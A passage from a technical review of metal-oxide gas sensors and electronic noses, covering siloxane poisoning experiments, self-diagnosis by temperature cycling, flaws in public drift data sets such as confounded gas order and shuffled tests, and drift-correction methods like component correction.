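Metal-oxide sensors lose their response to some gases much faster than to others. In *Siloxane treatment of metal oxide semiconductor gas sensors in temperature-cycled operation* (2020), Schultealbert, Uzun and colleagues poisoned a commercial tin-dioxide sensor in twelve steps at Saarland University in Germany. In the first eleven steps, they exposed it to 10 to 13 parts per million (ppm) of the siloxane HMDSO for hours at a time, with the sensor at 300, then 400, then 500 °C. In the last step, they exposed it to 2,500 ppm for 16 minutes at 700 °C. They measured its response to 2 ppm of acetone, carbon monoxide and hydrogen before the first step and after each one.

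They took these measurements with temperature cycling, in which the heater steps the film through a series of temperatures. Gases react differently at each temperature, so one sensor delivers several readings, much as an array does. Sudden steps also separate two reactions that overlap at constant temperature. Just after a drop from 450 °C, the film holds more trapped electrons than it can keep at the lower temperature, and the gas releases them. If G is the film's conductance (the inverse of its resistance), then

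d(ln G)/dt ∝ k

where k is the rate constant, a measure of how readily the gas reacts with the surface. After a jump back up to 450 °C, oxygen traps electrons again, and the time this takes gives the rate of the oxygen reaction.

The dose is the concentration multiplied by the exposure time. At 300 °C, the rate constants fell as follows:

| Total HMDSO dose (ppm-minutes) | Hydrogen: share of original rate constant | Acetone and carbon monoxide: share of original rate constant |
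|---|---|---|
| about 2,000 | 50–60% | about 40% |
| about 6,000 | about 30% | about 5% |
| about 41,000 | 13% | near zero |

The steady-state response, which a sensor would give at constant temperature, changed differently. The first treatment left it almost unchanged for all three gases, with a small rise for hydrogen. The second sharply reduced the response to acetone and carbon monoxide but hardly affected the response to hydrogen, which rose above its original level with further treatments. The paper's abstract describes an early rise for all the gases, which its detailed results do not fully support. Rüffer and colleagues saw a clearer rise when they ran a commercial sensor inside a mobile phone, where several parts emit siloxanes. The sensor's response to ethanol first increased, then fell almost to zero within two weeks.

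Schultealbert and colleagues explain the rise by competition between the two reactions. At constant temperature, oxygen keeps trapping electrons while the gas keeps releasing them. In simplified terms, the response depends on the ratio of the gas reaction's speed to the oxygen reaction's speed. If silica slows the hydrogen reaction to half its original speed and the oxygen reaction to a quarter, the ratio doubles, and the sensor responds more strongly to hydrogen even though both reactions have slowed.

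A function test briefly exposes a detector to a known gas to see whether the detector responds. A tin-dioxide sensor at constant temperature could pass a function test that uses hydrogen even after losing most of its response to carbon monoxide.

Selective loss also changes the patterns a classifier uses. Before poisoning, the readings at 300 and 350 °C distinguished hydrogen from the other two gases, and the reading at 150 °C distinguished carbon monoxide from acetone. After a single treatment, the patterns for acetone and hydrogen ran nearly parallel across the temperatures, which makes them very hard for a classifier to tell apart.

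Engineers sometimes deliberately poison a sensor to make it selective for hydrogen. In her doctoral thesis, *Siloxanvergiftung von Metalloxid-Gassensoren im temperaturzyklischen Betrieb* (2021), Schultealbert compared such a sensor with an unpoisoned one that relied on a trained model. Both tracked a reference instrument costing more than €30,000, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.97. During building work on the same floor, the trained model's hydrogen reading rose steeply, probably because of a substance missing from its training data, while the poisoned sensor was largely unaffected. The next day she released limonene, a compound with a citrus smell. Only the poisoned sensor responded, but the unpoisoned one still had a membrane that keeps limonene out.

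### How quickly indoor air could deliver the dose

The European standard for household flammable-gas detectors, EN 50194-1, requires them to still work after 40 minutes in 10 ppm of HMDSO, a dose of 400 ppm-minutes. Schultealbert and colleagues calculate that air at the German guideline limit for cyclic siloxanes, 0.4 milligrams per cubic metre, would deliver the same dose in about 5 to 11 days, depending on whether the dose is measured by the mass of siloxane or the number of molecules.

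Most homes have cleaner air than that. In a German survey cited in the paper, 90% of homes had no more than 0.059 milligrams per cubic metre. At that level, a detector would take roughly five to ten weeks to receive the standard's test dose. It would take six months to a year to receive the first treatment in the paper's experiment, which was about five times the test dose. Household detectors are supposed to last for years, so the standard's test dose looks low even for ordinary homes.

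### Self-diagnosis by temperature cycling

If poisoning affects some parts of a temperature cycle more than others, a sensor could use one part to identify the gas and another to monitor its own condition. *A novel approach for detecting HMDSO poisoning of metal oxide gas sensors* (Schüler, Sauerwald and Schütze, 2015) reports two experiments, also at Saarland, that tested this idea.

In the first, they gave a tin-dioxide sensor HMDSO doses of up to 340 ppm-minutes and recorded its response to clean air, carbon monoxide and ethanol at two humidities. They then trained a classifier to recognise five levels of poisoning from the raw conductance curves. When any of the gases could be present, it was right 81.2% of the time, and all its errors were between neighbouring levels. In clean air, it was right 97.5% of the time.

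Conductance rises when a reducing gas arrives and, at these doses, also when HMDSO poisons the film, so a high reading could have either cause. Clean air can serve as a reference sample for telling them apart. It contains no reducing gas, so a change in conductance there points to a change in the sensor itself.

The sensor still has to recognise clean air while it is being poisoned. Schüler and colleagues therefore rescaled each curve so that its values ranged from 0 to 1. Poisoning changed the level of the curve much more than its shape, so the rescaled curves separated clean air from the two gases at every dose. The system could therefore use the shape to check for clean air, then estimate the poisoning from the level. In this experiment, however, even the rescaled curves drifted too much for the system to distinguish carbon monoxide from ethanol reliably.

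The second experiment used two new sensors, a different temperature cycle and doses of up to 900 ppm-minutes. This time the classifier used short stretches of the rescaled curve soon after each temperature change. Although it was trained only on data from before the poisoning, it identified clean air, carbon monoxide and ethanol correctly in every case on the first sensor, even after the full dose. The second sensor gave similar results. The same rescaled readings were a poor guide to the damage, giving the correct poisoning level out of six only 48.8% of the time, compared with 80.3% for raw readings in clean air. Schüler and colleagues suggest switching between a temperature cycle designed for identifying gases and one designed for diagnosing the sensor.

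These results are promising, but the test was easy, with only three categories and two gases. The largest dose was also less than half that of the first treatment in the 2020 experiment, a treatment that substantially slowed the surface reactions. Self-diagnosis is also harder at high doses because the same baseline conductance can correspond to two different doses. Schüler and colleagues cite earlier work in which the baseline rose with the HMDSO dose and then fell.

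### Later work at Saarland

Schultealbert tested several commercial sensors with octamethylcyclotetrasiloxane, or D4, a cyclic siloxane common in indoor air. She trained models to estimate the total concentration of organic vapours in random gas mixtures, then tested them as the sensors became poisoned. After 56 ppm-minutes, a seventh of the standard's test dose, one sensor's model was no better than always guessing the average. Most of the others failed by about 190 ppm-minutes. D4 did more damage than HMDSO in her comparison, so passing the standard's test may be weak evidence that a sensor can withstand siloxanes in real rooms.

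When she retrained the models on data from the poisoned sensors, most worked up to much higher exposures, about 300 ppm-minutes. The sensors' readings still held enough information to estimate the vapours, but the relation learned from the new sensors no longer fitted.

One sensor, the SGP30, lasted much better. Rüffer and colleagues, who work for its manufacturer, Sensirion, had reported only minor changes in the SGP30 in their own tests, while two rival sensors lost more than 90% of their response. In Schultealbert's experiment, the SGP30 still lost up to half its response to some gases, but another commercial sensor lost almost all its response to every gas she tested.

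For self-diagnosis, she measured how long oxygen takes to restore the trapped electrons after a jump to high temperature. Air always contains plenty of oxygen, so this test needs no gas cylinder. As poisoning progressed, the recovery time rose from 0.06 to 4.2 seconds in the worst-affected sensor and from 0.62 to 1.9 seconds in another. Schultealbert, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Compensating the Quantitative Signal of Metal Oxide Semi-conductor Gas Sensors*, call this time "only slightly dependent on the gas atmosphere". In the thesis, however, 1 ppm of most gases shortened it by up to 30%, and 1 ppm of acetaldehyde more than doubled it in one new sensor. These changes are small compared with the seventyfold rise in the worst-affected sensor, but they could hide early poisoning or be mistaken for it.

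The same measurement can also correct the sensor's output, because the gas and oxygen reactions slow down together. Schultealbert, Baur and colleagues demonstrated this for a tin-dioxide sensor in *Studying the effects of siloxane poisoning* (2023). But the corrections in the thesis worked almost entirely for total concentrations, and Schultealbert calls measuring individual gases with a poisoned sensor an unsolved problem. An electronic nose has to tell gases apart, so it would benefit least from these corrections.

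### Limits of the experiments

The 2020 experiment followed only one sensor, and the claim that gases remain identifiable after 900 ppm-minutes is based on only two. Manufacturers rarely disclose what their films contain, so it is hard to predict which other sensors would behave the same way.

The order of the measurements could also have made the diagnosis look more accurate than it was. Schüler and colleagues recorded the poisoning levels one after another, so their classifier may have picked up other changes over time, as in the wind-tunnel recordings that Dennler and colleagues examined. Schüler's team found no significant effect of ageing on gas identification over 106 hours, which makes this less likely.

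All these experiments used siloxanes. *Rational Design and Fabrication of MEMS Gas Sensors With Long‐Term Stability* also lists sulphur compounds and nitrogen oxides as common poisons, and a diagnosis that works for silica may not work for them. Schultealbert found hints of this in a field test. One sensor's models soon became useless and its oxygen reaction slowed, unlike in the laboratory, so she suspected a different poison. Another sensor drifted although its oxygen reaction did not slow, so a diagnosis based on that reaction would have missed the drift.

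It is also unclear whether a large dose over a few hours does the same damage as a small dose over years. Schultealbert knew of no data comparing equal doses delivered at different speeds. Rüffer and colleagues exposed sensors to 250 ppm of a siloxane for up to 200 hours to approximate ten years at 0.04 ppm. If dose is concentration multiplied by time, 200 hours of this exposure is about 14 times the ten-year dose. The estimates of how long poisoning takes in a home are therefore rough.

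### Why data poisoning is different

Data poisoning changes what an AI model learns, for example when an attacker adds mislabelled images to its training data. Sensor poisoning usually happens by accident, after training, and leaves the classifier unchanged. It is more like a camera gradually losing its sensitivity to red but not to green or blue. The pictures would still look sharp, but a classifier that relied on red to recognise inflamed skin would start to miss it. Cleaning the training data would not help, because the fault is in the camera.

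## Recordings of the same sensor array over one to three years

The poisoning experiments compressed months or years of exposure into a few hours. To observe drift at its natural pace, a laboratory has to expose one array to the same gases repeatedly for a year or more. Few groups have done this and published the results, so most of what researchers know about the long-term accuracy of electronic noses comes from a small number of public data sets. One of the most popular has a serious flaw that went unreported for eight years.

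### Three years with 16 sensors

Most studies of drift correction use recordings that Vergara, Vembu and colleagues introduced in *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (2012). The team made 13,910 recordings over 36 months at the University of California San Diego, using a single array of 16 metal-oxide sensors. Computer-controlled equipment exposed the array to ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol and toluene, one at a time, at concentrations between 5 and 1,000 ppm.

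The two public descriptions give different start dates for the recordings. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) gives January 2007, while the repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift at Different Concentrations* (2013) gives January 2008. Both give February 2011 as the end date, so 2008 fits the stated length much better.

The public files contain eight numbers per sensor for each recording, or 128 in all. One is the largest change in resistance from the baseline, and another is a normalised version of it. The other six describe how quickly the sensor responded and recovered. They come from a running average of the changes between successive readings:

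y[k] = (1 − α) · y[k−1] + α · (R[k] − R[k−1])

Here R[k] is the resistance at time step k, and α sets how quickly older changes lose weight in the average. The team used α = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. At 100 readings a second, the average then mainly reflects changes over roughly the last tenth of a second, one second and ten seconds, respectively. For each α, they kept the maximum of y while the response built up and the minimum while it died away.

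They then grouped the recordings chronologically into ten batches. Within each of the first nine batches, the gases are easy to tell apart. The repository lists accuracies of 98.9% to 100% for a support vector machine trained and tested on different recordings from the same batch. This type of classifier places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples of each.

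Accuracy across batches is much lower. *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (Zhang and Zhang, 2015) reprints results for a support vector machine without drift correction. In one test, it was trained on batch 1 and labelled every later batch. In the other, it was trained from scratch on each batch and labelled the next one. The table also shows the most common gas's share of each batch.

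| Batch | Months | Recordings | Share of the most frequent gas | Accuracy after training on batch 1 | Accuracy after training on the previous batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 4, 8–10 | 1,244 | 43% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| 3 | 11–13 | 1,586 | 31% | 61.0% | 87.8% |
| 4 | 14–15 | 161 | 40% | 50.9% | 90.1% |
| 5 | 16 | 197 | 32% | 18.3% | 56.4% |
| 6 | 17–20 | 2,300 | 26% | 28.3% | 42.5% |
| 7 | 21 | 3,613 | 21% | 28.8% | 83.5% |
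| 8 | 22–23 | 294 | 49% | 20.1% | 91.8% |
| 9 | 24, 30 | 470 | 21% | 34.3% | 63.0% |
| 10 | 36 | 3,600 | 17% | 34.5% | 22.6% |

The classifier trained on batch 1 averaged 38.9% accuracy over the nine later batches and mislabelled about 8,300 of their 13,465 recordings. A standard support vector machine outputs a label without a probability, so an operator who saw only the labels would have had no warning. *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* describes the loss on these data as a fall from 95% to less than 60%, which understates the loss for this classifier.

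Accuracy declined unevenly. It fell from 50.9% in batch 4 to 18.3% in batch 5, a month later, and then recovered a little. A straight line fitted to the accuracy loss over the first 15 months would not have predicted the drop in month 16.

Retraining on the previous batch raised the average to 68.0%, but on batch 10 the retrained classifier did worse than the one trained on batch 1, although its training data were two years newer. Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, mention a deliberate five-month gap in the recordings to let the sensors become contaminated. The list of months contains two gaps of that length, and batch 10 comes right after one. The repository also had to replace the batch 10 file in 2013 because the last 120 lines contained corrupted values, but those lines are only 3% of the batch and can't explain such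 a low score.

### Uneven batches

Drift causes only part of this loss, because the mix of gases also changes from batch to batch. Toluene changes the most, with 74 recordings in batch 1, five in batch 2, none in batches 3 to 5 and 467 in batch 6. A classifier trained on batch 5 has no category for toluene, so it mislabels every toluene sample in batch 6 and can't score above 79.7%. It scored 42.5%, so it also mislabelled nearly half the samples of the other five gases, and the missing category explains about a third of its errors.

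Some batches also contain too few examples to learn from. Batch 4 has only 12 recordings each of ethanol and ammonia, and a classifier trained on it was then used to label batch 5.

The mix of gases in a batch also affects what counts as a bad score. Because nearly half of batch 8 is ammonia, a program that ignored the sensors and always answered "ammonia" would score 49%, while the classifier trained on batch 1 scored 20%. In batch 5, always answering with the most common gas would score 32%, compared with the classifier's 18%.

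A batch of low-concentration samples can resemble a batch recorded by weakened sensors. *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* cites a warning by Chang and colleagues that researchers need to separate real drift from differences in concentration between batches.

### Shuffled tests and later batches

Many papers have reported near-perfect scores on these recordings, usually using ten-fold cross-validation. In this method, researchers shuffle the recordings, divide them into ten parts, and test the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. Schaller and colleagues compared this with a time-ordered test, in which they trained the classifier on batches 1 to 5 and tested it on batches 6 to 10. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall (the share of a class's samples that the classifier identifies) with precision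 (the share of its labels for that class that are correct).

| Classifier | F1, shuffled recordings | F1, later batches |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.50 |

After shuffling, the training data almost always include recordings of the same gas from the same month as the test recording. Because the training data cover every stage of the drift, the classifier is never tested on unfamiliar drift.

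A shuffled test is also a poor way to choose a classifier. Logistic regression, which bases its answer on a weighted sum of the readings, came last of the four in the shuffled test but beat both the support vector machine and the decision tree on the later batches. The support vector machine's score fell from 0.98 in the shuffled test to 0.43 on the later batches.

The uneven batches exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Toluene makes up about 2% of the recordings in the first five batches (79 of 3,633) and 17% in the later five. But none of the 17 methods that Schaller and colleagues compared with their own, including neural networks designed for data that change over time, scored above 0.60 on the later batches.

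Their conclusion that much of the drift is linear is weaker. They based it on the accuracy of a support vector machine, which was 97% with flat boundaries and 98% with curved ones. But they had shuffled the recordings, so the classifier had examples from every period. The comparison shows that nearly flat boundaries can separate the gases once the classifier has such examples, but not how the readings move over time.

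Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026), in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, held out each of the ten batches in turn and trained on the other nine, leaving one gas out of the training data each time. Accuracy on the five familiar gases was between 85% and 89%. This is far better than in the time-ordered test, but the training data usually included batches recorded after the one being tested, which an engineer wouldn't have for a deployed nose.

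They left out one gas to test whether the system could recognise a sample as unfamiliar. They scored this with the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a random unfamiliar sample receives a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method based on distance from the known categories reached 0.97 on their own recordings of diseased acorns, but only 0.63 on the 36-month data, where the best method reached 0.77. The instruments and substances differ, so drift may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, unfamiliar samples are harder to detect when the readings for familiar gases have shifted.

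In the acorn recordings, shuffling can leak which jar a reading came from as well as when it was taken. Each class had 330 readings from just 15 jars, with about 22 closely spaced readings per jar. The file doesn't record which reading came from which jar. Siwek and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping neighbouring readings together when they divided the data, but they acknowledge they can't guarantee independence. Their accuracy of about 99% on known classes may partly reflect the classifier recognising individual jars.

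### A year with 62 sensors

The 36-month files are also limited because they contain only the computed features. Wörner and colleagues published their own 12-month data set partly for this reason. It includes the full resistance curves from all 62 sensors, with the time of every reading. The set has 700 recordings from 39 days, beginning in February 2024.

The sensors' baselines varied by 26% to 41% over the year. Some of that drift may have come from extra measurements that the team periodically ran to imitate realistic operation and left out of the published data.

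A classifier can use each sensor's change relative to its baseline, which may stay more stable than the baseline itself, so variation in the baseline does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Wörner and colleagues document the drift, but they report no accuracy for a classifier trained early in the year and tested later, so their paper does not show how the drift affects the learned categories.

Anyone who uses the data to measure that effect has to watch the order of the samples. On every measuring day, the team ran the same sequence:

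1. three samples of 5% ethanol in water
2. three of diacetyl, a buttery-smelling compound, at 0.1 ppm
3. three of diacetyl at 1 ppm
4. three more of ethanol
5. three of 2-phenylethanol, which smells of roses, at 200 ppm
6. three of 2-phenylethanol at 1,000 ppm

The 18 measurements took 20 minutes each, or six hours in total, so 2-phenylethanol was always measured at least four hours after the start. If the sensors warm up during the day, or traces of earlier samples build up in the tubing, those effects will differ between the classes. A classifier could then use the time of day to help identify the substance. Testing on held-out later months would not reveal this, because the sequence was the same all year.

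The team chose the fixed order to keep other influences constant while they studied long-term drift. This order suits comparisons of one substance across months but makes it harder to test whether a classifier can tell substances apart. The two rounds of ethanol offer a partial check. Both use the same solution, so a classifier that can distinguish them is picking up the time of day or traces of the diacetyl that came in between.

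### Thirteen weeks of patients' breath

This problem is more awkward in medical recordings, because researchers can't choose the order in which patients fall ill. For *Breath-Dx*, Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues (2026) collected breath samples from 1,234 people at two Russian clinical centres over 13 weeks. Participants were healthy or had one of eight diseases. They all breathed into a bag, and the same model of 17-channel electronic nose analysed the samples.

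The team trained ten kinds of model to recognise each group, first with random splits and then with whole weeks held out. Holding out weeks lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.12. These are the four examples they list:

| Group | Model | AUC, random split | AUC, held-out weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | InceptionTime | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Hepatitis B or C | CatBoost | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Graphormer | 0.83 | 0.77 |
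| Healthy people | Convolutional network | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The differences are larger than they look beside those in the 36-month data, because an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For healthy people, the margin above 0.5 shrank by more than two-fifths. The study was also short, and the held-out weeks were not always the later ones. The diabetes models, for example, were trained on weeks 4 to 13 and tested on weeks 1 to 3.

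Poddiakov and colleagues also trained a model to predict the day of measurement from the raw sensor data. Its median error was two to three days out of 71, and it relied mainly on shifts in the baseline. They trained it on the full data set, so it may do worse on new recordings, but the sensor data clearly contained a lot of information about the date.

A model can exploit that trace whenever a disease is more common in some weeks than others. For instance, all the tuberculosis patients came from a separate institute that joined for the last two weeks. With a random split, a model could score well on tuberculosis by recognising late recordings, without detecting anything in the breath. The loss on held-out weeks also reflects both drift and the change of patients from week to week, with different ages and treatments.

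### Gases recorded weeks apart

In the wind-tunnel recordings that Dennler and colleagues examined, gas and date coincide almost completely, whereas disease and date coincide only partly in the breath study. Vergara, Fonollosa and others published the wind-tunnel data in 2013, separately from the 36-month set. They placed 72 sensors at different positions in a wind tunnel and released ten gases over 16 months, varying the wind speed and heater voltage and repeating each combination 20 times.

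Readers could take "a random order" in the original description to include the order of the gases. Dennler and colleagues found the true order from the recording times in the data file names. The original team had never alternated gases from one recording to the next. Jordi Fonollosa, who helped make the original recordings, co-wrote the re-analysis.

This is why the classifier described earlier scored 94.3% before any gas had been released. Subtracting the opening baseline did not solve the problem, because the sensors' drift within a recording had also changed over the months. Accuracy still reached about 80% after 35 seconds, then jumped to nearly 100% at 40 seconds, when the sensors were probably fully exposed to the gas. There is no way to tell how much of that final accuracy comes from the gas.

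To get a fairer estimate, Dennler and colleagues looked for the data with the least drift. They kept only methanol, ethylene and butanol, which the original team had recorded close together in time. They dropped the type of sensor that drifted most and used a sensor board with less drift than average. On the raw readings, a classifier was still right about 75% of the time before the gas arrived, and its accuracy hardly changed afterward. With the baseline subtracted, accuracy stayed close to the chance level of 33% until the gas was released, then rose to slightly above 60%.

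So the score was much lower with three gases than with ten, the opposite of what one would expect. The 60% isn't the array's true accuracy either, because the chosen board sat to one side of the gas plume and probably received less gas, which would make recognition harder.

Dennler and colleagues identified at least 17 publications that tested gas classifiers on the data and might have overestimated the classifiers' accuracy. They also worry that researchers may have abandoned good methods because those methods, tested on sound data, could not match the inflated scores. Studies that used the recordings to estimate the distance to a gas source are not affected, since they depend on how the gas concentration fluctuates and not on which gas it is.

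### A brain-inspired smell circuit

One of the 17 publications, *Rapid online learning and robust recall in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit* (Imam and Cleland, 2019), attracted attention well beyond sensor research and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. It describes a network modelled on the olfactory bulb, the first part of a mammal's brain to process smells. Imam and Cleland ran the network on Loihi, an Intel chip whose artificial neurons communicate through brief pulses. They reported that it learned odours rapidly and could still identify them when noise had corrupted many of the sensor readings.

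Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker (2023), in *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, ran new experiments with the original code and raised three objections:

- The data suffer from drift, and the gases were not in random order.
- The network has a limited ability to generalise across repeated presentations of the same odour.
- A simpler measure of the distance between patterns performs as well and needs less computation.

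The journal published the critique in 2024, and Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024) answered it there with a *Reply to* all three points.

The file names, which anyone can check, show that the ten learned categories differed in recording period as well as in gas. This doesn't prove that the circuit relied on drift, but it makes the circuit's success in telling the categories apart weak evidence that it recognises odours. The claim that the circuit can restore a corrupted pattern is less affected, because restoring a pattern is the same task whatever made the patterns differ.

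The objection about repeated presentations matters more for practical use. An electronic nose makes a new recording each time it samples the air, and drift makes that recording a little less like the stored one. A circuit that recognised corrupted copies of a stored recording but not fresh recordings of the same gas would be of little use outside the laboratory. A proper test would require several recordings of each gas from different periods, with recordings of different gases interleaved in time, which the wind-tunnel data don't contain.

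*A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation*, from June 2026, still recommends the wind-tunnel data five years after the re-analysis, calling them "an ideal testbed" for algorithms that handle changing surroundings and ageing sensors. It mentions Dennler and colleagues only in its discussion of the 36-month data, and credits them with a warning about concentrations. The recommendation is a mistake because drift in the wind-tunnel data helps a classifier identify the gas. In a shuffled test, a correction method that removed the drift perfectly could therefore score lower than one that did nothing.

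### How to divide the recordings

An evaluation meant to predict how an electronic nose will perform in use should train the classifier on earlier recordings and test it on later ones. A shuffled test can't show how long the learned categories will last, though it can show whether the sensors distinguish the gases at all if the gases were presented in random order. In the wind-tunnel data, a random split that trains on 80% of the recordings puts about 16 of the 20 repetitions of each combination into the training set, so nearly every test recording has other repetitions of the same combination there.

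Holding out a whole batch or week, as Siwek and colleagues and Poddiakov and colleagues did, keeps those closely related examples out of the training data. But if the training data include later periods, the classifier is interpolating between periods it was trained on, which is easier than classifying data from after the training period. The length of time between the training and test data matters too. In the 36-month data, a classifier trained on one batch and tested on the next scored from 23% to 92%, so a single accuracy figure for later data means little without the dates and the number of examples.

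Splitting recordings by time can't fix a data set in which each gas appears in only one period, because some gases will have no training examples and others no test examples. Dennler and colleagues recommend presenting gases in a pseudorandom (computer-shuffled) order. Where that isn't practical, they advise recording several batches under the same conditions at different times, so that researchers can train on some and test on others. They also want laboratories to measure a reference gas at short intervals, record temperature and humidity, and publish the exact time of each recording.

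Researchers can also run a simple check on data sets that include the full sensor curves. They train the classifier on readings from before the sample arrives, when it should do no better than chance. If it does better, it is using something other than the smell to identify the sample. This check is possible with the wind-tunnel data and the data of Wörner and colleagues. The 36-month files contain neither the raw curves nor the time of each recording within a batch, so outsiders can't run the check on them. The order in which the gases were presented could therefore partly explain the near-perfect accuracies within each batch, but it could not explain the large losses between batches.

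### One array, one history

The 13,910 recordings of the 36-month set show precisely how often a classifier failed on one array, but they contain only one history of drift, and more recordings from that array would not change that. Accuracy on a second array of the same sensor models, run beside the first, might have collapsed in month 10, in month 30, or not at all. Wörner and colleagues also followed a single instrument.

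The wind-tunnel data suggest that sensors of the same type can drift differently. The 72 sensors were mounted on nine boards, each with the same eight sensors. Drift was strongest on the boards near the centre line of the tunnel, where the gas was most concentrated. Dennler and colleagues suggest that exposure to the test gases may itself have caused some of the long-term drift. If so, two identical electronic noses would drift differently depending on their exposure to gases.

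Laboratory figures may be too pessimistic or too optimistic for the field. The San Diego array was exposed to gases at up to 1,000 ppm thousands of times, more exposure than many noses would ever receive. But it was exposed to one gas at a time under tightly controlled conditions, without the damp air, unknown mixtures and silicone vapours of a kitchen or landfill site. The 36-month recordings show that a trained classifier can become useless within 16 months even in a well-run laboratory, but they can't be used to set a service interval for a different instrument elsewhere.

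## Trials of methods that correct drift

A full recalibration takes many fresh labelled samples, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer. Some need one reference gas, measured regularly. Others use only the original labelled recordings, a few labelled samples from each new period, or ordinary unlabelled readings. A published accuracy means little unless the reader knows how many labelled samples the method used and whether its designers chose the settings using the test data.

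### Subtracting the drift direction

The simplest correction handles each sensor separately. According to *Calibration Update and Drift Correction for Electronic Noses and Tongues*, Haugen and colleagues measured a standard sample at regular intervals while monitoring fish and milk spoilage, and used those measurements to correct the sensors' signals. The method is easy to apply but assumes that drift is linear over time.

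Component correction treats the array as a whole. An engineer measures the same reference sample repeatedly, so any lasting change in the readings must come from the instrument or its surroundings. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, gives the main direction of this change, p. The engineer then removes everything that lies along p from each new reading:

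X_corrected = X − (Xp)pᵀ

Each row of X holds one reading from all the sensors, and p is a unit vector. Xp gives the component of each reading along p.

Take the two-sensor nose again, with ethanol as the reference sample. Suppose its reading moves from (2, 1) to (2.6, 1.8) over several months. The change is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1, so it serves as p. If ammonia drifts by the same amount, the correction works perfectly:

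| Sample | Reading | Extent along p | Corrected reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol, new sensors | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Ethanol, drifted sensors | (2.6, 1.8) | 3.0 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Ammonia, new sensors | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Ammonia, drifted sensors | (1.6, 2.8) | 3.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) |

The two gases remain almost as far apart as before, because the difference between them lies nearly at right angles to p. The correction may remove the difference between other gases. If acetone gives (2.6, 1.8) on new sensors, its corrected reading is (0.8, −0.6), the same as ethanol's, so the nose cannot distinguish the two even on the day the sensors are installed.

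A uniform loss of sensitivity causes a worse problem. If both sensors lose a fifth of their sensitivity, ethanol's reading falls from (2, 1) to (1.6, 0.8), so the drift lies along the same direction as ethanol's response. Component correction then turns every dose of ethanol into (0, 0). If clean air also reads (0, 0), the nose can no longer distinguish ethanol from clean air. Ammonia drifts along a different line, so the correction doesn't fully stabilise its readings. Multiplying both sensors' readings by 1.25 would have corrected the drift for both gases.

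Artursson and colleagues introduced component correction for gas sensors in 2000. *Calibration Update and Drift Correction for Electronic Noses and Tongues* describes their trial, in which a metal-oxide array measured hydrogen, ammonia, ethanol, ethene and their mixtures for two months. Throughout the trial, the team also measured a reference mixture of all four gases at their average concentrations. Component correction gave better recognition than either no correction or a multiplicative correction, so drift in that array was evidently not a uniform loss of sensitivity.

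The method did less well on the 36-month San Diego recordings. Zhang and Zhang reprint an average accuracy of 45.7% for component correction over batches 2 to 10, against 38.9% for the support vector machine without correction, both starting from batch 1. Component correction scored lower on four of the nine batches, including the first three, when the sensors had had the least time to drift. Differences in set-up may explain part of this, but one would also expect such results from a method that removes some gas information along with the drift.

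The choice of reference gas also matters. Bax, Prudenza and colleagues (2020), in *Drift compensation on electronic nose data*, used a commercial nose that is automatically checked against n-butanol, and report that this check removed drift only for odours chemically similar to n-butanol. One alternative, common principal component analysis, looks for drift directions shared by all the gases in the training data. It has performed as well as ordinary component correction with the best reference gas, without requiring the engineer to guess which gas is best.

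### References from the cleaning cycle

Many electronic noses flush their sensors before each sample. *Drift Reduction For Metal-Oxide Sensor Arrays Using Canonical Correlation Regression* (Gutierrez-Osuna, 2000) used readings from this existing routine as reference measurements. The instrument washed its ten metal-oxide sensors for ten seconds with air bubbled through dilute butanol, then passed filtered air over them for three minutes and the sample for 90 seconds. The wash and the filtered air stay nearly the same over time, so variation in the readings from those stages comes mainly from drift.

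Call the wash and filtered-air readings x and the sample reading y. The method finds combinations Ax and By that are as strongly correlated as possible, then predicts y from By by ordinary regression. Since By varies together with the cleaning stages, the prediction should consist mostly of drift. The classifier works on what is left:

z = y − WBy

where W holds the regression coefficients.

In the trial, Gutierrez-Osuna measured 374 samples of ginger, red pepper, cumin and cloves on 24 days over three months. The classifier was trained on samples from up to ten days and then labelled samples from a later day. Accuracy fell as the gap between training and testing grew, but only without drift correction. Corrected accuracy levelled off at about 95% with ten days of training data. *Calibration Update and Drift Correction for Electronic Noses and Tongues*, a review, puts the uncorrected accuracy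 at 70–80%. It also reports that longer gaps harmed the correction, whereas the original paper reports that they brought a slight improvement.

The method needed no extra reference samples. Removing ten combinations, the number suggested by an analysis of the full data set, brought only modest gains on later days. Gutierrez-Osuna instead chose three "after some experimentation" and added the date of each sample to x. The paper describes no separate data for making these choices, so the 95% is probably somewhat optimistic. The correction also used unlabelled readings from the test day, which is possible for an instrument that processes a day's samples together but not for a gas alarm.

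### Removing what the labels do not explain

Orthogonal signal correction removes variation in the labelled training data that is unrelated to the labels, and it needs no reference gas. Suppose the training data contain ethanol at (2, 1) and later at (2.6, 1.8), and ammonia at (1, 2) and later at (1.6, 2.8). Both gases have shifted by (0.6, 0.8), so the shift doesn't help tell them apart, and the method removes it.

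Orthogonal signal correction works only if the training data cover enough time for the drift to appear and include each gas throughout that time. In the wind-tunnel recordings, the team measured each gas in a different period, so drift is closely tied to the labels and the correction would tend to keep it.

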